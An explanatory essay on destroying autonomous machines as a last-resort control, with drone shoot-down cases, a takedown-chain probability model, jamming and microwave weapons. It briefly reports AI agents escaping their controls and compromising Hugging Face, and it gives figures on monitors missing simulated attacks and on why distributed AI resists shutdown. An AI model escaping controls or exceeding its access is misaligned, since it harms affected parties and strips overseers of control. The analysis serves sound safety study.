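# The limits of physical destruction as a last-resort control over autonomous machines

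## What it means to stop a machine by destroying it

People usually stop a machine by giving it a command to stop. When that fails, they can still jam its radio, shoot it down or bomb the building that houses its computers. Armies already jam and shoot at drones routinely. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the same measures as the final safeguard against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. How well that safeguard would work depends partly on engineering and partly on who notices the trouble, who has the authority to act, and how long they take.

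President Donald Trump gave an everyday version of the idea on 2 September 2026, when the GB News presenter Bev Turner asked him whether there were guardrails against a worst case in which robots think for themselves and turn against humanity. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he answered, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026). That month Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted a version of the remark that included the word "Boom". Trump did not say what the gear was. It could be a switch, a jammer or a gun, which fail for different reasons.

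The idea of controlling an intelligent machine by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He allowed that they might keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then humanity would feel "greatly humbled". He did not examine whether anyone would manage to cut the power when it was needed.

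In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they made. He objected that they may act too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before braking can help, and when a machine handles information faster than its owners can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the owners to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. He also described a slower case, in which the owner of a bottle factory goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

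Wiener accepted that the switch works but denied that the person beside it would know when to use it. His evidence was thin by present standards (draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training), so the article is best read as an argument from principle about timing.

### Autonomy, remote control and automation

An autonomous machine senses, chooses and acts for some period without a person directing each step. The period can be brief, as when a drone flies its last kilometre with nobody steering.

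Under remote control, a person makes the choices and sends instructions over a control link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection through which a person or a distant computer steers the machine. Fixed automation makes no choices, so a garden sprinkler on a timer comes on even in the rain. These differences matter when trying to stop a machine, because cutting the control link leaves a remotely controlled aircraft without its pilot, while an autonomous one may keep flying.

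An autonomous machine can also be supervised. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" and expressly includes weapons with an override. A machine can therefore be fully autonomous in this sense and still have a working off switch, so calling it autonomous doesn't tell us whether anyone has lost control of it. Academic writers prefer to describe a person as "in the loop", approving each engagement, or "on the loop", watching and able to step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories, and complains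 that people use such terms interchangeably, confusing what a machine can do with what policy allows.

Losing its communications link can move a machine from one category to another. In an earlier version of its directive, the Department of Defense required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, after losing communications, pick targets that no authorized operator had selected. Someone has to decide in advance what a machine does when nobody can reach it, and jamming the machine can trigger that behavior. A machine can also escape control without being autonomous. The target drone that the US Navy lost over California in 1956 was an ordinary radio-controlled aircraft.

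A drone or robot is one object in one place, whereas an AI model is software that can run as many copies on many computers at once. Axios points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines and there is "no single plug to pull". In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI safeguards might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. Switching off the original system may leave other copies running, and it does not undo what people and other programs have already done with its output.

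### The order of controls

The ways of stopping a machine run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Command. An operator tells the machine to stop, and the machine has to receive the instruction and act on it.
2. Withdrawal of access. The operator revokes the passwords, accounts and network connections that the machine needs for its work.
3. Power cut. Someone disconnects the electricity, which does little at first to a machine with a battery or a generator.
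4. Electronic takedown. Someone outside uses radio or microwave energy to cut or fake the machine's signals, or to upset its circuits.
5. Kinetic takedown. Someone outside damages the machine with guns, missiles, interceptor drones or bombs. Lasers belong here too, because it is the damage that stops the machine.

Most of what AI companies call a kill switch is at the top of this list. According to Axios, OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its agents escaped their controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole customer account,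 and that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Neither measure damages anything, and an operator can reverse both.

The order reflects severity and cost, and people do not always try each step in turn. For example, nobody sends a stop command to an incoming enemy drone before trying to destroy it.

A last resort is a method people use to stop a machine after ordinary controls have failed, and it must work without the machine's cooperation. Commands never qualify, because the machine has to receive and obey them, and a broken receiver prevents that as much as software that ignores the command. Withdrawing access and cutting power can work without the machine's cooperation, but operators do both routinely, so they count as ordinary controls. Electronic and kinetic takedown remain when those controls fail.

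A last resort is credible if it would probably work in time and its users would accept the consequences. The second condition is easy to overlook. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical access to shut a system down, and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable substitute for the service. Suppose a government could certainly stop a rogue program by blacking out its national grid for a month. The method would be reliable, but its credibility would depend on how bad the alternative looked and whether ministers could agree about that in time.

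In military strategy, "credible" has another meaning, describing a threat that the other side believes. Deterrence works by influencing somebody's decision. A government that expects missiles to hit its data centre may close the data centre itself, but only if it knows about the threat, cares about it, and can still change course. Destruction doesn't depend on any of these conditions. A bluff may therefore deter a government even if the missiles would have missed, and a missile may stop a machine that no threat could influence.

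A built-in off switch is part of the machine it is supposed to stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorization, so that withholding it would cut off an AI system's computing power. Such a switch can work very well, but unlike a bomb, it depends on a mechanism inside the chip. According to Axios, the think tank acknowledges that present versions of the mechanism would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it.

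### The takedown chain

A last resort works only if six steps, together called the takedown chain, all succeed. Someone must notice that the machine is dangerous, and someone with authority must decide to act. They must find the machine and reach it with a signal or a weapon. The attack must disable the machine, which must then stay stopped, with no repair, restart or replacement copy.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a shorter sequence for interventions against AI in general: detect, understand, decide, intervene. The takedown chain treats understanding as part of the decision and splits "intervene" into four steps, because a physical attack can fail at each one separately.

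The probability of stopping the machine is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(notice) × P(decide | notice) × P(find | notice, decide) × P(reach | the first three) × P(disable | the first four) × P(keep stopped | the first five)

The upright bar means "given that", so the third term is the chance of finding the machine given that someone has noticed the danger and decided to act. If each of the six terms is 90%, the overall chance of success is about 53%. At 95% per step it is about 74%, and at 80% it is about 26%. To get 90% overall, each step has to succeed about 98.3% of the time. These figures illustrate how the multiplication behaves and are not estimates for a real weapon.

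The multiplication rule does not require the steps to be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of a similar product in their own accounting. Independence matters when the figures come from separate trials, say 90% for noticing from a radar test and 90% for disabling from a firing range, because those figures are not conditional on the earlier steps. Six such figures multiply to 53%, but the actual success rate can range from 40% to 90%. If the six kinds of failure never occur in the same attempt, their 10% shares add up to 60% and only 40% of attempts succeed. If they always occur together, 90% succeed. Shared weaknesses can therefore raise a single chain's success rate, because a further failure makes no difference to an attempt that has already failed.

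Suppose a method of stopping a machine and its backup each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. If both rely on the same radar and the radar accounts for every failure, both fail together 10% of the time, and the backup adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. Because such failures are possible, the number of safeguards is a poor guide to safety.

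Figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, give an idea of how large the effect can be at the noticing step. The company ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. It caught the other 12 on some runs, so the average catch rate must have been at least 23%. If each run had been an independent draw at that rate, about three attacks would have escaped all ten runs, instead of 20. Repeating a check helps much less than it would if the runs were independent when the monitor tends to miss the same attacks each time.

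A further problem, probably the most serious for a last resort, is that people turn to destruction only when ordinary controls have already failed. Whatever defeated the stop command (a communications breakdown, a stolen password, an attack nobody had imagined) may also keep people from noticing the problem or cut off the person who must decide. A success rate measured under normal conditions will therefore tend to overstate how well destruction works in an emergency. Delay in one step can also make later steps harder, because the machine may move, or somebody else may come to depend on it, while people are still deciding.

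The 53% figure can also be too low, because defenders may get more than one attempt. With a 53% chance each time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 78% of the time, and at least one of three about 90%. This assumes that the machine has not already done its damage and that later attempts do not fail for the same reason as earlier ones. Some steps can also be almost eliminated. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits and precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. Similarly, a guard who may fire on anything that crosses a fence has almost nothing to decide, but will sometimes shoot the wrong thing.

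### The shutdown assumption

Many arguments about AI rest on the shutdown assumption, the premise that people could always stop a dangerous AI by physical means if they had to. Those who dismiss the risk use it to end the discussion. Trump's "little gear" is an example. *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* (Nair, 2026) reports that within two weeks of that interview, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" during a live call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

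People who take the danger seriously also rely on this last resort, usually in a milder form. A proposal to license AI chips assumes that someone outside an AI system will be able to deny it hardware when necessary. The Center for a New American Security sets a major condition for its own version, that countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips coordinate so that all such chips carry the licensing mechanism.

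Anyone who assumes that people can always stop a machine by destroying it needs to defend the word "always". Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a model on known infrastructure is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. They claim only that it works when people identify the danger in time, can reach the parts responsible, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard.

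## Runaway machines that their owners tried to shoot down

Armed forces have lost control of their own drones several times, and the best-known attempt to shoot one down failed. Such a drone ought to be the easiest machine to destroy, because it is a single aircraft in plain view that does nothing to avoid being hit. The armed forces also knew the aircraft's design and roughly where it was, and nobody disputed their right to destroy it.

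### The Battle of Palmdale

At 11:34 am on 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an F6F-5K Hellcat from its missile test centre at Point Mugu, on the Californian coast. The Hellcat was a Second World War fighter converted to fly by radio, and the Navy planned to use it as a target for an experimental missile over the Pacific. Operators on the ground were to steer it at take-off, then hand control to a crewed "mother plane". But the Hellcat stopped responding to commands, turned away from the ocean and climbed southeast towards Los Angeles. Cougar News gives two possible causes, a failed transmitter on the ground or a broken receiver in the aircraft.

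According to Pageant's *The Battle of Palmdale* (1957), the Navy had launched over a thousand drones in ten years without a runaway, but it armed the mother plane in case one occurred. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander J. J. Kurowski, had instructions to fire only over water. This gave him little time before the Hellcat drone recrossed the coast, and his aircraft was barely faster. He fired all of his roughly 200 rounds and missed.

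According to Rasmussen's *The Battle of Palmdale*, the Navy called for fighters within minutes of losing control of the Hellcat. Two F-89D Scorpion jets took off from Oxnard Air Force Base three minutes after the alarm sounded there and caught up with the Hellcat at 30,000 feet. Each jet carried 104 unguided rockets and no gun. Air Force planners had intended crews to fire the rockets in large numbers into formations of Soviet bombers, so that no single rocket had to be accurate, but the Hellcat was a lone propeller aircraft flying at perhaps 180 miles per hour.

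*The Battle of Palmdale*, by the X-Hunters, a group that searches for aircraft wrecks, describes what went wrong next. Because the drone was turning almost continuously, the crews chose the automatic firing mode meant for attacks in a turn. A design fault, identified later, kept the rockets from firing. The crews then had to aim by eye, but the Air Force had removed the Scorpions' gun sights a month earlier because pilots with automatic fire control supposedly did not need them. Pageant adds that the radar system coped badly with such a slow target, and that the 20-ton jets risked overrunning it because they had to fly fast to avoid stalling. Each pilot made ten passes and broke off seven of them.

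On the remaining passes, the pilots fired all 208 rockets. They claimed one hit and one possible hit, while The X-Hunters count none. The Air Force suggested that the crews had fired from too close for the rockets to arm. The Hellcat flew on until its fuel ran out, about two hours and 25 minutes after launch. It crashed in the desert east of Palmdale, cutting three power lines on the way down.

The rockets did far more damage than the drone. They started brush fires across the hills north of Los Angeles, one of which came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. The Santa Barbara Independent gives the usual total of 1,000 burned acres and says 500 firefighters took two days to put the fires out. That total may be too high, since the three main fires in The X-Hunters' account add up to about 600 acres, and Pageant cites a fire department figure of 435 acres of watershed. In Palmdale itself,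 fragments went through the walls of houses and riddled a moving car. A rocket wrecked a truck just after two workmen had left it to finish lunch under a tree. Nobody was hurt, largely by luck. Five days later, 175 rockets were still missing. The Air Force had said they would disarm themselves after a miss, but it now warned that a slight jolt might set one off.

Air Force officers considered waiting. By then the wind had carried the drone towards emptier country, where a crash would probably harm nobody, but the drone had already turned back towards Los Angeles once and could do so again. They decided to shoot while the ground below looked safe. This was defensible, since the chance of a crash in a city was small but they thought the chance of hurting someone with rockets was smaller. They underestimated the danger from the rockets because the land was drier and more populated than it looked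 from 30,000 feet.

The Air Force argued that the situation had been unrealistic because the target was too slow and the pilots were working outside the normal air defence system. That explanation is fair to the pilots, but it is not very reassuring about shooting down a machine as a last resort. In an emergency, people use whatever weapon is ready, and somebody probably chose it with a different target in mind.

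### Shoot-downs that worked

On 13 September 2009, an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed US Air Force drone, lost its satellite link while flying a combat mission over Afghanistan. Its pilot, at a base in the United States, tried repeatedly to regain control and could not. The drone was heading for Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield to bring it down before it crossed the border. A military spokesman told Air & Space Magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the military gave the order only after exhausting every option for regaining control.

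Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The rest became public only the following year, when Chivers, Gall and colleagues described leaked military reports of the incident in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*. After the missile hit, the satellite link came back. It was too late to save the $13 million aircraft, but the controllers used the link to steer it into a remote mountainside. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries or damage. It puts the crash at about 5:30 a.m. but does not give the time control was lost, so the length of the response is unknown.

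Ukraine had a similar problem over Kyiv on 4 May 2023. According to an air force statement in Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023), operators lost control of a Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 at around 20:00 during a scheduled flight, and commanders ordered mobile fire groups, the small teams that defend the city against drones, to destroy it. The shootdown was reported by 23:06, so the episode lasted at most about three hours. The air force suspected a technical malfunction. Its spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, said in Ukrinform's *Downed Bayraktar TB2 was only drone in Kyiv airspace* that there had been "no other options" and that nobody was hurt. He added that a drone flies on for at least a few kilometres after being hit, which is an important concern over a city.

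The motive and the damage are less certain than the official account implies. The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* finds that account plausible but does not rule out that nervous air defenders mistook the drone for a Russian one. Russia had attacked Kyiv the night before, and the TB2 flies somewhat like certain Russian drones. Falling drone debris reportedly set fire to a shopping centre that evening, apparently miles from the shoot-down, and city authorities were still trying to establish the details.

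The largest runaway was an S-70 Okhotnik, an experimental Russian combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes. A jet shot it down on 5 October 2024 near the Ukrainian-held town of Kostiantynivka. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that the jet was apparently a Russian Su-57 fighter. Analysts thought that the Russians had lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, cites unnamed Russian defence officials who said that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort aircraft shot it down for safety. But Jennings notes that the wreck contained munitions, which suggests a combat mission. Neither government had officially explained the incident when these accounts appeared, and the accounts do not include how long the drone had been out of control.

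The missile stopped the S-70, but the wreckage fell on other people's homes. A local official quoted in Espreso's *Ukrainian forces down Russian aircraft in Kostiantynivka, Donetsk region* (2024) said debris had damaged several private houses but caused no casualties. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* describes photographs of charred remains on a house that had caught fire. Both outlets first reported that Ukraine had shot down a crewed Russian jet, so for some hours people on the ground misunderstood what they had seen.

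Russia probably also failed in one of its aims. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) argues that Russia most likely fired to keep an intact secret aircraft out of Ukrainian hands, and that it risked losing the far more valuable Su-57 to do so. Ukrainian forces nevertheless recovered large, fairly intact pieces. Ending a machine's flight is easier than destroying it so thoroughly that nobody can learn from it. US forces faced the harder task in August 2025, when a Reaper made a forced landing in the Middle East. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, explains that a damaged wire had cut off its fuel and that its crew kept control for nearly ten minutes without power. That drone never ran away, but US forces still had to destroy it on the ground.

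These aircraft had limited fuel and would all have come down eventually without being shot at. Their owners fired to control where and when they came down. The Scorpions were airborne in three minutes, but their crews spent much of the flight waiting for the Hellcat to leave populated areas. The F-15E also had to fire over ground that the controllers had chosen. If the government had not cared about the people below, the crews could have fired sooner in both cases, though the Scorpions at Palmdale would presumably still have missed.

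### Safeguards fitted before take-off

Rocket engineers build in a flight termination system, a device that ends the flight on command, rather than rely on a fighter to catch a stray rocket. A safety officer typically compares the rocket's track with boundaries set before launch. If the rocket strays outside them, the officer sends a coded radio signal to a receiver on board, which shuts down the engines or sets off a charge that breaks the rocket apart. In some newer systems, an onboard computer checks the rocket's position against the boundaries and acts without a signal. Test aircraft can carry similar devices.

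Such a system avoids most of the problems that occurred over California. Nobody has to chase the vehicle or aim at it, and people decide the hardest question, when to destroy it, calmly before take-off. However, someone must have fitted the device beforehand, and its receiver, battery and charge must still work when needed. Like any built-in off switch, it is therefore not a true last resort, although it can work when the flight computer has failed completely.

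A destruct device's reliability depends partly on what it shares with the ordinary controls. Suppose the Hellcat had carried a destruct charge. If the ground transmitter was at fault, a destruct signal sent through it would have failed too, but one sent through a separate transmitter would have worked. If the aircraft's receiver was at fault, only a second receiver would have helped. Engineers normally keep the destruct equipment separate from the steering equipment to avoid such common-cause failures.

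The War Zone describes self-destruct devices as one normal precaution for military drones that go astray, but says that forces more often keep a fighter ready. This may be partly because an explosive charge endangers the people who service the drone every day.

A milder built-in safeguard is a preset procedure that the aircraft follows when it loses its link. Such a procedure may have operated on 24 November 2025, when a US Reaper from Kunsan Air Base in South Korea came down in the Yellow Sea. Military sources told The Korea Daily, in *U.S. Reaper drone crashes into sea between Korea and China, cause unknown*, that the drone had become uncontrollable and that someone may have brought it down deliberately. Asked about this by The Korea Times (2025), an official replied that the drone had followed safety protocols "by descending to a designated ocean zone". The reply leaves open whether a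 person or a program chose the descent, but it does not describe a shoot-down. The 8th Fighter Wing's *MQ-9 involved in incident off the shore of Maldo-Ri Island* (2025) reports no injuries or damage to public property. If the official's description is right, this runaway ended more cleanly than any other described here.

Programmed responses can also go wrong. In August 2023 another Reaper lost its link three seconds after touching down on a runway. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the drone's software set the engine to full power and took off again, as its designers had intended for a link lost at high speed. Six seconds after lift-off the link came back and control automatically returned to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at ground idle from the landing. The Air Force lost the aircraft. Each rule made sense on its own, but the designers had apparently not allowed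 for a link that failed and recovered within seconds.

### Why a lone runaway is an easy target

Three of the four attempts to shoot down a flying runaway succeeded, if the official account of the Kyiv case is right. Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because a drone destroyed over a capital city is more likely to make the news than one destroyed over an empty desert. Still, the one failure was in 1956, with unguided rockets and no gun sights, and the attempts with modern missiles succeeded. It seems reasonable to expect that an air force with a suitable weapon nearby will usually bring down a single stray drone it can see, though the wreckage may sometimes fall on homes.

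Owners cannot always locate a runaway machine. In May 2009 a US Predator drone lost contact with its ground station and did not return to its base. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) records that investigators presumed it had crashed, but nobody had found the wreck four months later. An owner in this position knows at once that something is wrong, which is the first step of the takedown chain, but has nothing to shoot at.

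The successful cases also depended on devoting many resources to one machine. In Afghanistan the Air Force could assign a fighter and a team of controllers to a single Reaper. At Palmdale the crewed aircraft used up all their ammunition on one Hellcat drone, so they could not have fired on a second. Interception rates from current wars are better evidence of what happens when hundreds of drones arrive together.

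None of these aircraft reacted to the attack. The Reaper carried missiles and bombs, but with its pilot cut off it held a course that took it out of the country. The Hellcat turned because of a fault, not because of the jets behind it, but its turns still forced the crews to use a firing mode that didn't work. A machine that turned because it had detected the jets would have been harder to hit. If it had been looking for something to attack, its remaining fuel would have been a poor guide to how long its owners could safely wait.

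## Electronic takedown: jamming, spoofing and microwaves

Shooting at a runaway drone can scatter rockets or wreckage over the people below, as it did at Palmdale. Radio and microwave weapons avoid part of that danger, and a defender can keep using them as long as the power lasts. Three of the main methods interfere with signals the machine receives: jamming its control link, jamming or faking its satellite navigation, and taking over the control link with false commands. High-power microwaves instead disrupt or damage the machine's circuits.

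### Attacking the signals

An operator can steer a drone by radio only if the signal stands out from the noise at the drone's receiver. A jammer masks the signal by adding noise on the same frequencies. The defender first has to find those frequencies by listening, as Terzi and Khomovska explain in a study of Ukrainian air defence for the Snake Island Institute, a defence research centre. The effect depends on how much power reaches the receiver, so a weak jammer close to the drone can drown out a strong transmitter many kilometres away, and a jammer that works at one kilometre may do nothing at ten.

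When its link is jammed, a drone does whatever its designers programmed it to do without a signal, so jamming may not bring it down. It may land, hover or return to its starting point, according to Wouters (2026), a policy brief on drone warfare. A hovering drone comes down when its battery runs out, but one that gets home can fly again. Some attack drones carry on towards the target. The jammer's operator doesn't choose among these outcomes and may not know which to expect.

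Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt because its signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres to the ground. A receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns out those signals and leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations whose timing gives a false position, so the autopilot steers to the wrong place.

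Ukraine has used spoofing widely against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds itself. Wouters notes that a Shahed communicates with its ground station only before launch, so in its basic form it has no control link to jam in flight. But it did rely on satellite navigation, and Ukraine's Pokrova system broadcasts false signals over large areas. Terzi and Khomovska cite reports that during an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones lost their position while others turned back towards Russia or flew towards Belarus. Spoofing also affects ordinary receivers, so some people's smartphones show false locations during air-raid alerts.

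A drone that loses satellite navigation may still have inertial sensors, which estimate its position by adding up measured accelerations. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, the estimated position is wrong by about ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the estimate off by about 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Jamming can therefore cause a miss if it covers much of the route, but may make no difference if it begins just before the drone reaches its target.

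In a protocol takeover, the defender takes control of the drone instead of only jamming its link. A protocol is the set of rules and formats for the messages on a link. The defender identifies the protocol, then sends commands that the drone accepts as its operator's, telling it to land somewhere safe. When this works, the drone lands intact and no debris falls. But the defender must already understand the protocol, and a link that properly checks who sent each command will reject the forged ones.

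All three methods need a signal to attack. A drone that navigates with its own sensors and follows a target with its own camera can keep operating despite them, even if it has a radio for other purposes.

### How drones came to need fewer signals

The first Shaheds flew to preset coordinates, barely manoeuvred and were easy to suppress electronically, according to a spokesman for an air defence regiment in Kyiv quoted by Kyiv Post. In mid-2023 Russia began fitting them with a better antenna that had four elements, and Odessa Journal describes later versions with 12 and 16. These antennas combine the signals from their elements so that interference from a jammer's direction largely cancels out, and extra elements help them cope with more jammers at once.

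The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) gives three main reasons why Shahed strikes had become more effective: the 16-element antenna, targets closer to the front or the border, and cameras and modems that let operators change a drone's course in flight. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Experts Discuss Iranian Drone Capabilities* (2026), said the drone's makers had used off-the-shelf parts to achieve many of the capabilities of US military GPS equipment.

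The modems are an exception to the general trend. Russia was adding a radio link to a drone that had flown without one, so that operators could view the drone's camera feed and redirect it in flight. The link also gives the defence a signal to detect and disrupt.

Russian forces depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for some of their longer-range attacks. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit distant supply routes. The institute expected attacks nearer the front to continue. It also described Russian work to support long-range drones with mesh networks, in which radios relay signals to one another. Withdrawing access is a milder control than jamming, and SpaceX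 could use it only because it ran the service.

Near the front, Russia responded to jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable. Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, credits Russia with the first fibre-optic FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries video to the pilot and commands back, so there is no radio link to jam. Epirus (2026), an American maker of microwave weapons, quoted the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Russia was fielding fibre-optic drones with a range of 50 kilometres (31 miles).

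*Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), written for the US Army, describes several drawbacks of the cable. The spool's weight reduces the explosive load, and a long trailing line makes the drone harder to control. The fibre can break if the drone circles an object or catches the line in its propeller. Several fibres glinting in the light can also lead observers back to the launch site. A defender can cut the cable by hand, but Braszko reports that methods requiring physical access had not proved very successful. The drone is still under remote control throughout its flight, so the cable gives it a better-protected link but no more autonomy.

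On-board tracking gives a drone some autonomy, at least for the last part of its flight. An operator selects a target on a screen, and a chip in the drone follows the target's shape, so the drone keeps closing in even if jamming cuts the radio link. Wouters describes this system in interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones. It also suits attack drones, because a jammer beside the target is strongest during the final approach. Other drones can navigate with cameras instead of satellites, so a defender can't mislead them with fake satellite signals.

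### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

In June 2026 Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, made the boldest claim, that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Shahed in Kharkiv region with 95% of the engagement automated, from launch to destruction. The operator only had to click once, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The 95% figure is hard to interpret because the remaining 5% may include the most important decision. The interception was also a combat trial, so it is weak evidence about the drones that most units were flying.

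Other accounts are more cautious. Black, drawing on the Institute for the Study of War, wrote in November 2025 that AI was beginning to help drone operators on both sides. *Counter-UAS industry briefing (2)* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026), an April review for the trade press, found that remote piloting was "still ubiquitous" throughout Ukraine and that AI-based interceptors were only starting to arrive. Neither account directly contradicts Fedorov, since an army can run a successful trial while its pilots fly nearly all its other drones by hand.

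The Starlink cases support the cautious view. If Russian drones had been able to find distant targets unaided, the February block should have mattered much less. Ukraine depended on Starlink too. In October 2026, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) described losing the signal as a threat to the country's defence against drones. By late 2026, some drones could probably navigate or pursue a chosen target alone, but people still seem to have chosen most targets.

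### What jamming achieved in 2026

According to government figures cited by Butterworth-Hayes, electronic warfare accounted for 10% to 25% of Ukrainian successes against attack drones in early 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry reported intercepting or suppressing 5,833 of 6,462 drones in March, or about 90%. If the same shares held in March, electronic warfare stopped about 580 to 1,460 drones, or 9% to 23% of those Russia launched. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* reported a much higher earlier peak over a two-month period, apparently in late 2024.

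Better antennas could explain much of the decline, but the figures don't prove it. "Lost" and "suppressed" may not mean the same thing. Ukraine also acquired many more interceptor drones, which can destroy Shaheds before they reach the jammers, so jamming's share could fall even if jamming worked as well as before.

The 2026 breakdown is doubtful. It puts interceptor drones' share at 68% to 70%, but *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that the commander of Ukraine's unmanned air defence systems put it at 30% in February. The higher figure may be a success rate mislabelled as a share. Later totals don't help, because they often combine the methods. For example, the air force figure in NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) includes both drones shot down and drones jammed.

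The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) argues that jam-resistant Shaheds are pushing defenders back towards costly physical interception. The group promotes missile defence, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the antennas and cables also support it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia has also tried to jam Ukraine's interceptors, with early results that one American analyst considered mixed.

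### High-power microwaves

A microwave weapon sends an intense burst of radio energy in a narrow beam. Some of that energy creates electric currents in a drone's wiring and components. Weak currents may make a chip malfunction or restart, while stronger ones can destroy it. Small multi-rotor drones are vulnerable to either effect, because they stay upright only while their electronics keep adjusting the motors. One beam can affect several drones if they are close enough together. The weapon's effect does not depend on how a drone communicates, or whether it communicates at all.

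The British Army has tested a weapon of this type in West Wales. Soldiers brought down two swarms in a single engagement and more than 100 drones across all the trials, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, an account from Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry of Defence's own procurement body. The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025) puts each swarm at eight drones. In June 2026 the manufacturer, Thales, said an upgraded version had stopped 80 drones in trials at Pershore in England. Army Recognition's *UK Tests Thales RapidDestroyer Radio Frequency Weapon That Downed 80 Drones* (2026) cautions that these were reportedly individual scenarios, which are much easier than stopping 80 drones that arrive together.

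The best-known American result is from Camp Atterbury in Indiana, where Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas system on 26 August 2025. Epirus (2025) reported that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. In another scenario, an audience member chose which of two neighbouring drones to bring down first, and the other kept flying. Epirus ran the event within the site's range restrictions and arranged it for an in-person audience, which included observers from several US services and foreign countries. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) confirms that the 49 quadcopters fell. Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026) calls this a Department of Defense demonstration, which makes the result seem more independent than it was.

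The 61 successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because 49 of the drones flew into the same pulse. If all 61 had been independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would start at about 94%. Epirus' description suggests about seven separate firings, and seven successes out of seven give an interval that starts at about 59%. Both calculations assume that future targets will resemble the ones Epirus chose.

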